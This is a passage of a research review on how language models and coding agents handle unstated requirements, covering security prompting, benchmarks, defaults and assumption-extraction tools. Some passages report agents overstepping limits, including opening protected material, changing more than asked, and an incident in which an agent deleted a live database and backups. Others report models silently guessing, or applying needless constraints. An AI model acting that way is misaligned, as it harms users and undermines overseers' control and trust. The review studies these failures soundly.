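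Sometimes the model makes code more secure by breaking a requirement of the task. Patir and colleagues describe a task that required a particular encryption mode. After being prompted to criticise and revise its code, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini switched to a more secure mode, and the program meant to decrypt the result could no longer decrypt it.

In other cases the fault may lie with the test. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) examined six web tasks that a model passed with no security reminder and failed when the prompt included security requirements. Two failures were plain coding errors. In the other four, the program was stricter than the task demanded. One would not start with the benchmark's 11-character secret, and another required passwords of at least eight characters when the test used "pass1". The benchmark treats these as unneeded requirements, but many customers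 would want the password rule. A drop in functional passes therefore doesn't always mean a worse program.

### Vague requests and open conflicts

If models fail to apply their security knowledge because a request doesn't mention security, asking them to remove a safeguard might produce safer code than not mentioning it. Ma, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Poster*, report results consistent with this. They tested eight models in nine programming languages. Some requests were vague, such as "implement a login API", while others openly conflicted with good practice, such as asking the program to skip the check that a server is genuine. Experts, helped by automatic analysers and GPT-5, judged 66% of the programs written from vague requests to be vulnerable, compared with 52% of those written from conflicting requests.

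Ma and colleagues suggest that an explicit trade-off makes models more cautious. That is plausible, but the two groups contain different tasks, which could explain the 14-point difference. In the poster's example, the vague baseline prompt already appears to ask for secure code, and the improved version adds a list of specific risks such as command injection. If the other vague prompts follow that pattern, 66% is the failure rate for requests that mention security only in general terms.

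The improved prompts lowered the vulnerability rate by 37% to 45%, depending on the model. They worked least well when the request conflicted with good practice. In up to 19% of these cases, the extra guidance turned a secure answer into a vulnerable one. Mentioning security in the prompt evidently doesn't ensure a secure answer when the customer has asked for something unsafe.

### With reasoning switched on

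Yang and colleagues ran their models with extended reasoning turned off. A model that reasons before answering could consider confidentiality without being prompted to, so the plain-prompt results might be better with reasoning on. The evidence suggests some improvement, but less than one might hope.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are They All Good?*, read the reasoning of three early reasoning models (OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking) on 341 tasks from real software projects. They traced 53.6% of the faults to task descriptions that were unclear or lacked context, and 40.1% to the reasoning itself. Of the reasoning faults, 59.7% (about 24% of all faults) were missed implicit requirements, mostly for unusual inputs and error handling.

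The category of missed implicit requirements can include ones that the task stated. In the example Zhang and colleagues give, the model's plan wrote a file without first creating the folder for it, although the task description had said to create any folders needed.

A correct plan didn't guarantee correct code. Zhang and colleagues put the chance of wrong code after sound reasoning at 18.5%, although their counts (56 failures among 241 sound plans) give 23%. *Decalage* (2026) reports a similar gap in much smaller models writing C++. A security prompt changed the models' reasoning broadly but their code only in part, and the reasoning often mentioned checks that a keyword search didn't find in the program.

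Given a prompt that doesn't mention security, a reasoning model may reason only about functionality. In *SecPI*, Wang, Mündler and colleagues (2026) asked QwQ 32B, an open reasoning model, for a function that greets a user by name on a web page. Its reasoning covered how to produce the greeting but not the possibility that the name might contain a malicious script. When the prompt asked for secure code, the model's reasoning did address security, but the measure it settled on was stripping the spaces around the name, which gives no protection.

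Wang and colleagues then trained it on 1,327 programming problems for which a second model, DeepSeek-R1, had listed possible weaknesses before writing any code. With no mention of security in the prompt, the share of its CWEval programs that were both correct and secure rose from 48.2% to 62.2%. Much of what it learned seems to have been the habit of checking for weaknesses, because a version trained only on injection flaws, where an attacker's input runs as a command, also did better on memory flaws. The worked examples may also have taught it some facts about security.

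A stronger model shows the same gap. In *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, Claude Opus 4.5 with extended thinking wrote correct and secure applications in 61% of BaxBench tasks without a reminder and 82% when the prompt named the weaknesses to avoid. These estimates are rough because they come from only 28 pairs of tasks. The benchmark's published figures for the same model are 56% and 69%.

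Models may also use very little of the room they have for reasoning. *Compared to What?* (2026) studied scripts that set up servers and networks. Extended thinking reduced the density of security problems by 13.2%, while telling the model to think step by step had no clear effect. The typical model used 29 tokens, or pieces of words, to reason about a simple task and 151 to reason about a complex one, whose answer was more than 18,000 tokens long.

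More reasoning can also cause the opposite error, where a model applies a constraint that isn't relevant. Li and colleagues turned on thinking in four models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The models still did well when the hidden constraint applied. When it didn't, they were right at most 22% of the time, compared with 60% to 79% without thinking. Raising the thinking allowance from 256 tokens to 16,384 made almost no difference. The drop is so large and uniform that I wonder about the grading, which a single smaller model did for every answer. If the result holds for software, a reasoning model that remembers confidentiality may also block the doctors in a three-person practice from seeing the records of each other's patients.

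## Carrying known rules into unfamiliar situations

A designer who has thought of confidentiality still has to work out what it requires in a particular clinic. A language model's training text contains many ordinary patient portals, so the model can reproduce their safeguards without working out why they are there. Copying them is enough for an ordinary clinic, but an unusual one may need different safeguards to follow the same rule.

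### Recall and derivation

*Recall* here means producing a requirement because it usually comes with a certain kind of system. Web shops nearly always have logins, so a model that reads "web shop" will probably write a login page. *Derivation* means working out the requirement from a general rule and the facts of the case. For an ordinary system, both produce the same requirement, so the output doesn't show which one the model used. They give different results when the facts form a new combination, even if each fact is common by itself, so the problem is different from a lack of rare knowledge.

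One known rule is that only patients and the people treating them may learn about a patient's health. In a standard portal, the patient enters a phone number, the system texts a code to it, and anyone who types in the code sees the record linked to that number. This satisfies the rule as long as the person holding the phone is the patient.

If the clinic serves villages where each household shares one phone, the rule is the same, but the code proves only that somebody in the household asked for it. A husband can pass the ownership check and read his wife's test results, because the phone's number matches the one on her record. Anyone who sees a reminder that names the sexual health clinic can learn that she is a patient there without logging in. Confidentiality now requires a PIN that each patient keeps private, neutral wording in every message, and a way to replace a forgotten PIN without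 texting the new one to the shared phone.

The designer needs no specialist knowledge and only has to combine the fact that the household shares a phone with the fact that the code goes to it. A model relying on recall would specify texting the code in both clinics.

### Changing one fact

One way to test for derivation is to give a model two versions of a request that differ in a single fact, where that fact should change the answer. *The Model Says Walk*, which includes the car-wash experiments described earlier, does this for everyday choices. Someone who wants their car washed has to drive to the car wash, but someone buying a gift card there can walk. A model that has merely learned to answer "drive" to questions about car washes gets the first right and the second wrong. The study's measure is

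S = P(precaution | the constraint applies) − P(precaution | the constraint is absent)

where the precaution is the more laborious action, such as driving. A model that ignores the constraint scores 0, even if it always picks the precaution and so gets every question of the first kind right. A model that follows the constraint perfectly scores 1.

The researchers wrote 100 such pairs. In one, they changed a couch to a lamp, so the object was no longer too heavy to carry. Human raters scored 0.867, which is somewhat inflated because the same ratings decided which pairs to keep. Of ten models, DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as the raters (0.876), while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.816, GPT-5.4 0.610 and Llama 4 Scout 0.410. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a constraint that applied, so it would have scored perfectly on the first versions alone, but it also took the precaution in 18% of cases where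 the constraint was absent.

The models most often missed constraints that required an object to be at the destination. They chose correctly in 73% of those cases, compared with 92% to 100% for other kinds of constraint. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres fitted, they correctly chose driving 46% of the time on average.

So the better models respond to a changed fact in most everyday cases. The test made this easier by offering two actions to choose from, but somebody designing the shared-phone portal has to think of the PIN without seeing it on a list.

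### Familiar tasks with altered rules or names

Earlier experiments changed a rule in a familiar task. Wu and colleagues (2024), for example, had GPT-4 and other models add numbers in base nine instead of base ten, and accuracy fell. Small models still showed the weakness a year later. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% when the questions stated rules that contradicted what it had learned, and a 3-billion-parameter model's fell from 64.2% to 36%. In their reasoning, the models recited the usual rule instead of the new one.

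*Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) separated two skills that such tests tend to mix. The first is predicting what a program will do after a change. The second is true counterfactual reasoning, where the model must infer an unseen fact from what the program did, then work out what would have happened if something had been different. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o4-mini were almost perfect at the first and scored below half on the second.

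Changing the names in a problem but not its structure gives tighter control over difficulty. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models on 360 planning tasks, such as stacking blocks or routing lorries. Each task had one version with ordinary names and another with random strings in place of every name. Conventional planning programs perform identically on both. The table shows how many tasks each model solved.

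| Model | Ordinary names | Random strings | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −40.8% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −25.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | −11.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −12.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −5.7% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the eight kinds of task despite the random strings, so it may have recalled methods it had seen in training. But it lost seven tasks among those four kinds and seven among the four it never recognised, so recognition can't account for much of its success. It did reason for longer when the names were meaningless.

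Other models still depend heavily on names. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) renamed a growing share of the terms in a block-stacking puzzle. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with no terms renamed to 40% with all of them renamed. With more terms renamed, the model produced more malformed steps and more steps that broke the puzzle's rules, but it never declined to answer.

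Language models use new words less accurately than familiar ones, even when the prompt defines them. Pashby (2026), in *The Concrete-Arbitrary Gap*, wrote 500 kinship problems in plain English and again with invented words that the prompt defined. In one problem, Adam and Kevin are married and Iris is Kevin's parent. All four models correctly called Adam Iris's son-in-law. When the prompt instead used "fep" for marriage and "wug" for parenthood, three answered "husband" and one "brother-in-law". Across all the problems, accuracy with the invented words was 5.4 points lower for the strongest model and up to 35.6 points lower for the others. The definitions made those prompts longer, which may explain part of the difference. With up to 512 tokens of reasoning, every model came within 1.4 points of its accuracy in plain English.

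These experiments change only the wording and keep the correct answer the same. A model that succeeds with random strings may still fail in the shared-phone clinic, where the wording is ordinary but the correct answer is different from the usual one. *Caliper* (2026) found that familiar wording had a large effect on causal questions in subjects where everyday experience strongly suggests an answer, and almost no effect for nonsense content. Familiar words can therefore prompt the usual answer as well as help a model understand the question.

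Open-ended questions about altered premises are closer to design work. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on tracing the long-run consequences of a counterfactual change. All were far from perfect, and all did better on scientific and technical scenarios, where mechanisms are more stable.

### The missing experiment on requirements

No published study appears to vary how familiar a domain is while keeping its requirements equally hard to infer. The closest work in requirements engineering is about how people capture domain knowledge. Araújo and colleagues collected obstacles from earlier papers, including the difficulty of turning tacit knowledge into a form that others can reuse.

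Such an experiment could use the two clinics. The requests would need to be the same length and contain the same number of relevant facts. The requirements would also need to have the same form, because models guess conditional requirements less often than unconditional ones. The score would depend on whether the model changed its design when the phone arrangement changed.

Experienced designers would also have to attempt both versions, because people find it hard to separate a problem's logic from its content. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) cites older research in which people who could solve one problem failed at another with the same structure. A designer who has built twenty standard portals might also text the code to the shared phone.

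### Implicit Intelligence

*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026), from the training-data company Labelbox, is the largest test of unstated requirements in unfamiliar combinations. It tested 16 models on 205 tasks on a simulated iPhone. A typical request is to connect a colleague's wireless earphones so that two people can listen to a podcast with one earbud each. If the agent only connects the earphones, each listener hears half of a stereo recording. The agent should also switch the phone to mono, centre the volume balance, which starts out skewed to the right, and restart the podcast, which stops when the mono setting changes.

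The tasks fall into four categories. In 70 of them, the agent has to infer an unstated goal. Another 56 carry a risk of irreversible harm, such as deleting the only copy of a file. Privacy and security account for 46, and the remaining 33 depend on a user's disability or other accessibility needs.

The agent sees the request and a description of the apps and settings, but not the hidden rules or the marking scheme. It can look things up and take up to 50 steps, but cannot ask the user anything. Claude Opus 4.5 simulates the phone from a written script, and GPT-5.2 marks the result against a list of conditions, typically three to five. The strict pass rate counts a task as passed only if the agent meets every condition.

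To build the tasks, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter combined 303 real iPhone actions with invented users who differed in age, occupation and health. A model drafted each scenario and a leading model attempted it. If the attempt succeeded, the first model made the scenario harder, such as by adding a timing constraint, and the two models repeated this until an attempt failed or they reached the limit on rounds. A human author then revised the scenario, and two experts checked that an agent could discover the requirement and that ordinary users would expect it. Finally, the researchers kept a task only if at least one leading model scored 70% or less on it and at least one scored 100%.

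GPT-5.2-pro came first with a strict pass rate of 48.3%. It met 72.7% of the conditions on average, which implies that it met a little under half of the conditions in the tasks it failed. Labelbox's *Implicit intelligence*, an online leaderboard, adds results for later models on the same tasks. The table gives strict pass rates in per cent at standard reasoning settings, with the later models in the last four rows.

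| Model | All tasks | Unstated goals | Irreversible harm | Privacy and security | Accessibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 44.9 | 41.4 | 48.2 | 43.5 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 20.5 | 15.7 | 30.4 | 15.2 | 21.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.7 | 24.3 | 39.3 | 37.0 | 39.4 |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 48.3 | 51.4 | 48.2 | 47.8 | 42.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39.5 | 30.0 | 50.0 | 41.3 | 39.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38.5 | 45.7 | 35.7 | 30.4 | 39.4 |
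| DeepSeek V3.1 | 27.3 | 31.4 | 32.1 | 21.7 | 18.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52.7 | 50.0 | 57.1 | 52.2 | 51.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.4 | 35.7 | 46.4 | 50.0 | 39.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 28.6 | 32.6 | 21.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 43.9 | 42.9 | 46.4 | 50.0 | 33.3 |

Newer models did not always score higher. GPT-5.1 scored less than half as much as GPT-5, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored ten points below Claude Opus 4.6. The second difference could be partly noise, since each overall score has a margin of error of about six or seven points. Both lower-scoring models also took fewer steps per task (3.6 against 5.6 for GPT, and 4.6 against 5.6 for Claude), perhaps because their developers had trained them to finish sooner. The leaderboard doesn't include GPT-6 or the Claude Fable models.

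### How the agents failed

Sirdeshmukh and Wetter found three patterns in 156 attempts where an agent met some conditions but missed others it could have discovered.

The most basic mistake was exploring too little. One user wanted captions during a lecture that was playing through an Apple TV, which has its own caption settings. One lookup would have revealed this, but most agents turned on captions in the iPhone's settings. Eight models made this kind of mistake in 73% of the scenarios that involved sending sound or video to another device.

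Agents also left features partly configured. In the shared-earphone task, 89% of the models in the analysis switched on mono, but only 11% also centred the balance. In scenarios that required a flashing light to signal calls, five models often turned on the flash but not the separate setting that makes it work in silent mode.

In the third pattern, agents failed to preserve or restore the phone's state. A user editing video for two hours asked for less motion on the screen, and agents changed the setting for the whole phone with no plan to change it back. Ten models left out such a plan in 64% of requests that implied a temporary need.

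A software designer could make similar mistakes. An agent that never checks where the lecture is playing resembles one that never opens the document saying that households share a phone. It can't derive the requirement because it lacks one of the facts. The half-configured earphones are a better example of failed derivation, since the agent could have read the balance setting and had already seen why mono was necessary.

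Longer reasoning made little difference. Across six models, changes in the strict pass rate ranged from −3.4 to +1.5 points, well within the margin of error. (Labelbox's website reports an 18.2% gain for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the table on the same page shows a drop from 28.3% to 27.8%.) *The Model Says Walk* likewise found that telling four models to think step by step changed their scores by no more than 0.013. Reasoning did improve performance on Pashby's kinship problems, but there the prompt contained every necessary fact. Reasoning can't replace checking for facts the agent doesn't have, such as whether there is an Apple TV.

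### What the 48.3% means

The pass rate doesn't measure how often a model fails ordinary requests, because the researchers made tasks harder until a leading model failed and threw out those that every leading model passed. They also excluded tasks that no leading model could complete, which raises scores, but the procedure as a whole selects for failure. It can also affect the ranking, since the models used in the selection faced tasks chosen partly because they had failed them. This effect can't explain the low scores of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, which were not among the models named for the selection.

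There is no human score. The experts judged whether each expectation was reasonable after reading the solution, which is much easier than thinking of it during the task. Some tasks also depend on obscure product knowledge. In one, a user's phone is set to Swahili, which the live-caption feature doesn't support, and the agent is supposed to choose British English because the phone's region is Kenya. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter concede that this may test knowledge of the iPhone more than inference.

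The tasks also have no matching versions in which the hidden requirement is absent, so an agent that took every precaution on every request might do well, even though its users would find it tiresome. None of the tasks involves software design, in which a designer has to write rules in advance for people and situations that nobody can look up yet. The agent acts only once, for one user, in a world it can inspect. The benchmark is therefore better evidence about how agents overlook available facts than about how many requirements they would leave out of a specification.

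### When the relevant fact is somewhere else

An agent that does search may still miss a fact because the fact doesn't resemble the request. Li, Du and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Keep It InMind* with assistants that store what users tell them. A user mentions a tree-nut allergy and much later asks for a macaron recipe. The allergy matters because macarons contain almond flour, but a search for text similar to "macaron recipe" is unlikely to return it.

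GPT-5-mini made the connection in 84% of the benchmark's 125 such tasks when the personal fact was placed beside the request. When six memory systems had to retrieve the fact, the success rate was at most 14.4%, even though some of them recalled the facts almost perfectly when asked directly. A simple profile kept in the prompt throughout raised the rate to 68.8%.

These results suggest that a fairly small model can derive a consequence from two facts when it is given both. The 84% figure is favourable because placing the fact beside the request also signals that the fact matters. A coding agent could similarly miss a relevant fact if it searches a project for "appointment reminder" and never finds the note about shared phones, though coding agents also browse files in other ways.

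*AURA* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds a step in which the model infers what the user needs before it looks anything up. The test is set in a simulated town of five characters whose moods, plans and availability are hidden unless the model checks. A user who asks "where is Lin Wei?" may want to know whether she is free to talk. The model estimates the gap between the literal question and the likely need on a scale from 0 to 1, and a higher estimate allows more lookups.

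On 100 questions, AURA scored 0.804 for covering the hidden need, compared with 0.733 for an ordinary agent with the same lookup tools and 0.223 for a model without tools. Most of the improvement therefore came from having lookup tools. A simpler version scored 0.827, higher than the full system. It used the estimate only to limit the number of lookups and didn't let the model suggest which ones to make.

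The estimate did not predict well how much the lookups would help, since questions with larger estimated gaps benefited less. Without worked examples in the step's prompt, the advantage over the ordinary agent shrank from 0.163 to a statistically insignificant 0.035 on a 25-question subset.

The main results come from GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, which also marked the answers, but the advantage reappeared with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen-plus. Human raters who compared AURA with the ordinary agent showed no clear overall preference and rated AURA lower on factual accuracy. Li, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that AURA's answers contain more and that its lookups don't support all of the content. The questions also don't require much derivation. People often ask where someone is because they want to talk to them, so a model could recall that need instead of working it out.

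*EnigmaForge* (Eisner, 2026) gave more recent models a harder test of finding an unstated problem. The 25 models received bundles of invented letters, receipts and logbook entries that hid a logic puzzle with exactly one solution. Solving it also required outside knowledge, such as who discovered penicillin. Some prompts stated the question, while others left the model to work out what the documents required. To succeed, the model had to recover every fact and take the action prescribed by the rules in the documents.

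When no question was stated, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 80.1% of cases and GPT-6 Sol in 75%. Claude Opus 5.5 was second best at recovering facts across the whole test but succeeded in only 22% of these cases. Most models scored 9 to 37 points lower without a question, Grok 4.6 did equally well either way, and GPT-6 Sol scored 14 points higher. A content filter blocked Claude Fable 5.1 on 585 of 600 attempts, so its score means little.

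There is no human baseline here either, so nobody knows whether 80% is good. Even the prompts without a question included an instruction to determine what the record "ultimately requires you to figure out", whereas the clinic's request for a portal includes no hint that something is missing.

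## How a model fills the gaps with defaults

The clinic's request doesn't specify how long a patient stays logged in. A written specification could mark this "to be decided", but the finished site must either end the session at some point or leave it open. The model writes a likely continuation of the text so far, and that continuation becomes the site's rule. A model's *default* is what it produces on a point the request doesn't cover.

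Wu (2026), in *AssumptionMiner*, gives the example of a request for a login system that checks a user's credentials and returns a session token, the code a site uses to recognise a logged-in user. In fewer than a dozen lines, a typical model-written program makes at least five choices that the request left open. It stores passwords with MD5, which is far too weak for the purpose, sets no expiry date on its tokens, and keeps sessions in memory, so a restart logs everyone out. The other two choices concern what happens after three failed attempts and how the program searches its data. Nothing in the program marks these as choices, and a test that logs in and gets a token back will pass.

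### How often the default is good enough

A default can also be what the customer wanted. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed measurement of how often this happens. They studied the standing prompts that developers write into applications, for three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. For each task, they gathered requirements from published prompts, a model's brainstorming and errors in model outputs, then kept 20 that human annotators considered important.

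Each prompt stated ten of its task's 20 requirements, rotated so that every requirement appeared in half of the prompts. A script or a second model then checked each output against all 20. The second model's judgments matched human judgments 95.6% of the time.

Omitting a requirement lowered the share of outputs that met it by 22.6 percentage points on average, and by 93.1 at worst. Yet in 41.1% of cases (each combining one omitted requirement, one prompt and one model), at least 98% of the outputs still met the requirement. This happened in 70.7% of cases for format requirements, such as opening with a summary, and in 22.9% for conditional requirements (those that matter only for some inputs), such as warning travellers about the weather.

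Developers were poor at predicting which requirements they needed to write down. By default, the models met 65.2% of the requirements that came from published prompts, which means many developers were specifying things the model would have done anyway.

Some of the 60 requirements, such as using analogies, are more like preferences than things a designer should infer, so not every miss was a failure of domain inference. The result for conditional requirements is more worrying for software, because much of the clinic's list is conditional. The emergency override matters only when an unconscious stranger arrives, the removal of accounts only when somebody leaves, and the rule against double booking only when two patients press the button at the same time. If models handle these rules as they handled weather warnings, they will often leave out the requirements that don't come up on an ordinary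 day.

### Defaults that move

A model that meets an unstated requirement may stop meeting it after a small change to the rest of the prompt. Yang, Shi and colleagues found that the share of outputs meeting an omitted requirement varied across prompts with a standard deviation of 8.9 percentage points, more than twice that for stated requirements. The prompts differed only in which other requirements they mentioned.

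Updating the model had a similar effect. Across three versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3, compliance with 5.9% of omitted requirements fell by more than 20 points in an update, almost double the rate for stated requirements. Between the May and August 2024 versions of GPT-4o, outputs became 48% less likely to be easy to skim when the prompt didn't ask for skimmable text. A developer who had never written that requirement down would have had no reason to test for it.

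### What 2026 models do

Those models date from 2024 and early 2025. No newer study repeats the experiment, but several measure what current models do when a request leaves something out.

*Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026) tested whether a model given a user's preferences could choose the right kind of response and supply its content, such as a specific question or a workable repair. GPT-6 Astra's answers passed the checks 50.79% of the time when the required content was unstated and 94.40% of the time when it was stated. So the strongest recent models still fail much more often when a request omits what its author will check for, although some of the required content may have been specific to the test.

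*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) rewrote 48 computer tasks so that one kind of information was vague or missing. It tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, in four harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and runs it in a loop). The table gives percentages of runs.

| Request | Finished the task | Kept to the restrictions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 |
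| Goal missing | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 |
| Context missing | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 |
| Restrictions vague | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 |
| Restrictions missing | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 |

Users find out when the goal is missing because the work usually doesn't get done. When a restriction is missing, the agent appears to succeed because it finishes as often as before, but it breaks the restriction almost every time.

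However, the 4.7% is a poor estimate of how often agents fail to infer a restriction. For example, Huang and colleagues deleted the ban on accessing protected material from one scheduling request. A human assistant with the same request and tools might well have opened the material too. None of 2,880 runs both finished the task and complied, which suggests that the deleted words were often the only clue. Even a vague mention of the restrictions raised compliance to 46.6%.

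Vague maintenance instructions produce a related error. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) worded 69 operations, such as deleting a stale branch of code, in 32 ways each, from fully explicit to phrases like "the old one" that fitted several objects. They turned off the step in which the agent asks for permission. In 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs where an agent acted, depending on the model and harness, it changed the wrong thing or more than it needed to. Agents were only slightly less likely to act when the wording placed the operation on a shared or live system. Ji and colleagues cite a 2026 incident at PocketOS, which supplied software to car-rental firms. An agent working on a test environment, which nobody had told to stay within it, reportedly deleted the live database and its backups.

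More detail doesn't always improve the result. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) examined programming problems that models solved only after the researchers had made the wording vaguer. Renaming variables accounted for the improvement in 27% of these cases, and replacing specific terms with general ones in another 27%. The original words had apparently triggered a memorised solution to a different problem. A model's defaults can therefore override explicit details in a request as well as fill its gaps.

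### Twenty requirements at once

Even a high success rate on each requirement leaves a low chance of meeting them all. Suppose a request leaves 20 requirements unstated and the model meets each with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The chance that it meets every one is

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

or about 12%. For the clinic's seven, it is 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48. To have a 90% chance of meeting all 20, the model would need to meet each with probability 0.9^(1/20), or about 99.5%.

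Treating the requirements as independent is only an approximation, because one cause can affect several of them. A model that addresses confidentiality will probably add the login, the ownership check and the audit log together, and one that doesn't may omit all three. This clustering raises the chance of a perfect result above 12%. At the extreme, the model meets either all 20 requirements or none, and the chance of a perfect result is 90%. Meeting one requirement can also make meeting another less likely, for instance when a short answer has room for only some of them. If every output misses exactly two, each requirement can still have a 90% success rate while the chance of a perfect result is zero. The average number of misses is two in all of these cases.

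### How many outputs someone must check

A developer who doesn't know about a requirement can still discover it by noticing an output that violates it. *What Prompts Don't Say* gives a formula for how long this takes. One output reveals the problem only if the requirement is relevant to it, the output violates the requirement, and the reader notices. The chance of all three is

p = p(relevant) × p(violated) × p(noticed)

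where the second factor applies to relevant outputs and the third to violations. The chance that N independent outputs reveal nothing is (1 − p)ᴺ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one violation, this must fall to 0.05, which gives

N = log(0.05) / log(1 − p)

If the requirement is relevant in 20% of cases, the model violates it in half of those, and the reader always notices, then p = 0.1 and N is 28.4, so the developer must read 29 outputs. A reader who notices only half of the violations must read 59. If the requirement is relevant in only 1% of cases and the model still violates it in half of those, a reader who notices every violation must read 598.

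Each use of a finished program counts as an output. If a clinic's site doesn't check who owns a record, every attempt to open someone else's record succeeds, so p(violated) is 1. But a tester who opens only their own record never creates a relevant case, so p(relevant) is 0 and they won't find the flaw however many times they repeat the test.

### Why asking again may not reveal a guess

Another way to look for gaps is to have the model answer the same request several times. If the programs behave differently, the request was probably unclear. Several tools for detecting vague requests rely on this, but Richter and Papadakis (2026) found in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* that the programs often agree even when the request is underspecified.

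Three models wrote up to ten programs for each of 378 small Python tasks, working from versions of the descriptions that were ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. In 50.3% to 73% of the tasks, depending on the model and the kind of defect, all ten programs behaved identically on the tests. In 23% to 55%, the programs agreed on behaviour that failed the original tests. One task in the original set asks for the maximum value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs always returned the largest number of any kind, but the tests required the largest whole number.

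"Wrong" here means different from what the original author intended, which nobody could reliably recover from a description that contradicts itself. The agreement between programs is still a problem because it makes a guess look settled. Sampling more programs helps, but slowly. By the same kind of calculation as before, it takes about 300 programs per task to be 95% sure that any other reading has less than a 1% chance of appearing.

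These results are compatible with the unstable defaults that Yang, Shi and colleagues measured, because the two studies varied different things. A default can stay the same across repeated runs of one model on one prompt and still change when the model or the prompt is replaced. A developer who gets ten good results from a prompt has therefore learned little about what the next version of the model will do with it.

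### Whether the model says that it guessed

A default would do less harm if the model mentioned it in its answer. In *AgentHabit*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 86 everyday tasks, three times each, with another model playing the user. GPT and Claude models, except the smaller versions, tended to state their assumptions. Qwen and Google models often filled in missing information without saying so or asking. Song and colleagues point out that someone who relies on public transport might book a room based on a travel plan before finding that the plan assumes a car.

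Research agents, which search the web and write reports with citations, mostly give no such warning. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) removed the scope, the technical terms or the user's stated preferences from research questions and gave them to three agents. The agents most often answered without indicating that anything was missing. Their answers met less of the original need, but the share of citations that supported their claims did not fall significantly, so checking the sources would not have revealed the problem.

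The agents' search terms offer some evidence of where the missing information came from. When the scope was removed, fewer of the words in those searches came from the user's question, and more came from outside the question, earlier searches and the documents found. Wen and colleagues attribute these outside words to what the model learned in training.

In three of four conditions, quality fell more in runs where the agent stated an assumption than in runs where it showed no sign of detecting the gap. This may be because agents detect only the worst gaps, where any guess is likely to fail. A stated assumption still gives the user something to correct, even if the model doesn't ask about it.

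### Extracting assumptions from code

Wu's tool, AssumptionMiner, is meant to state the implicit assumptions in every program. It counts something as an implicit assumption if the prompt doesn't state it, the code behaves as if it were true, and some alternative would also satisfy the prompt but make the program behave differently.

The tool works in steps:

1. A model receives the prompt and the finished code, and lists every decision the prompt did not require, with a realistic alternative for each.
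2. It turns each decision into a record with a description, a severity and one of six categories: input checking, data format, error handling, storage, performance or security.
3. The tool parses the code into a tree of its grammatical parts and links each record to the parts that contain matching keywords and suit the category.
4. The developer reads the records and may change one, such as replacing MD5 with the stronger method bcrypt. A model then rewrites only the linked lines, with five lines of context on either side.

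Wu tested the tool on 180 short programming tasks with 676 recorded assumptions. The F1 score combines the share of recorded assumptions that the tool found with the share of its findings that were correct, and a perfect score is 1. The best combination of open models scored 0.816 when a finding only had to fall in the right category, and 0.662 when it also had to describe the same decision. GPT-4o wrote the list of recorded assumptions, and two developers checked it for only 30 tasks, so a decision that GPT-4o overlooked in the other 150 would not count as missed.

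Security was the weakest category, with scores of about 0.5 even under the lenient rule, although the benchmark contains only five security assumptions. Some findings were false. For example, the tool reported that tokens expired after an hour when the code contained no expiry. This is worse than reporting nothing because it can lead the developer to believe that a safeguard exists. The tool also missed decisions that leave little trace in the code, such as keeping users only in memory. A missing ownership check could be even harder to detect, because no line of code expresses the resulting assumption that any logged-in patient may read any record.

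The tool was only moderately accurate at tracing assumptions to code. It linked 56.9% of the checked assumptions to roughly the right lines, compared with 60.6% for plain keyword matching, though its selections were narrower on average. Having a model do the linking raised the tool's figure to 64.2%. When Wu revised one assumption per task, the tool changed less code than any alternative, but only 83.3% of the revised programs compiled, while every program from the other methods did. Programs usually failed to compile because one decision depended on another. Switching to bcrypt, for example, could break the code that handled a wrong password. None of the experiments tested whether the revised programs worked as intended or whether developers made better decisions when they had the list.

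### When later work rests on an early mistake

Coding agents increasingly build software over many requests, each starting from the code that the last one left. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) measured what happens when nobody checks the work between requests. They made 280 chains of 20 requests each from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. An agent received each request in a fresh conversation. They graded the result with hidden tests but never told the agent the outcome.

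The "assumptions" in the title are undetected errors in earlier code. They aren't guesses about unstated requirements, because Cuadron and Gupta revised the requests to cover what the hidden tests checked. For nearly all the models, the most common error was breaking something unrelated to the request. This is close to missing an implicit requirement, because people who ask for a new feature rarely add that the old ones should keep working.

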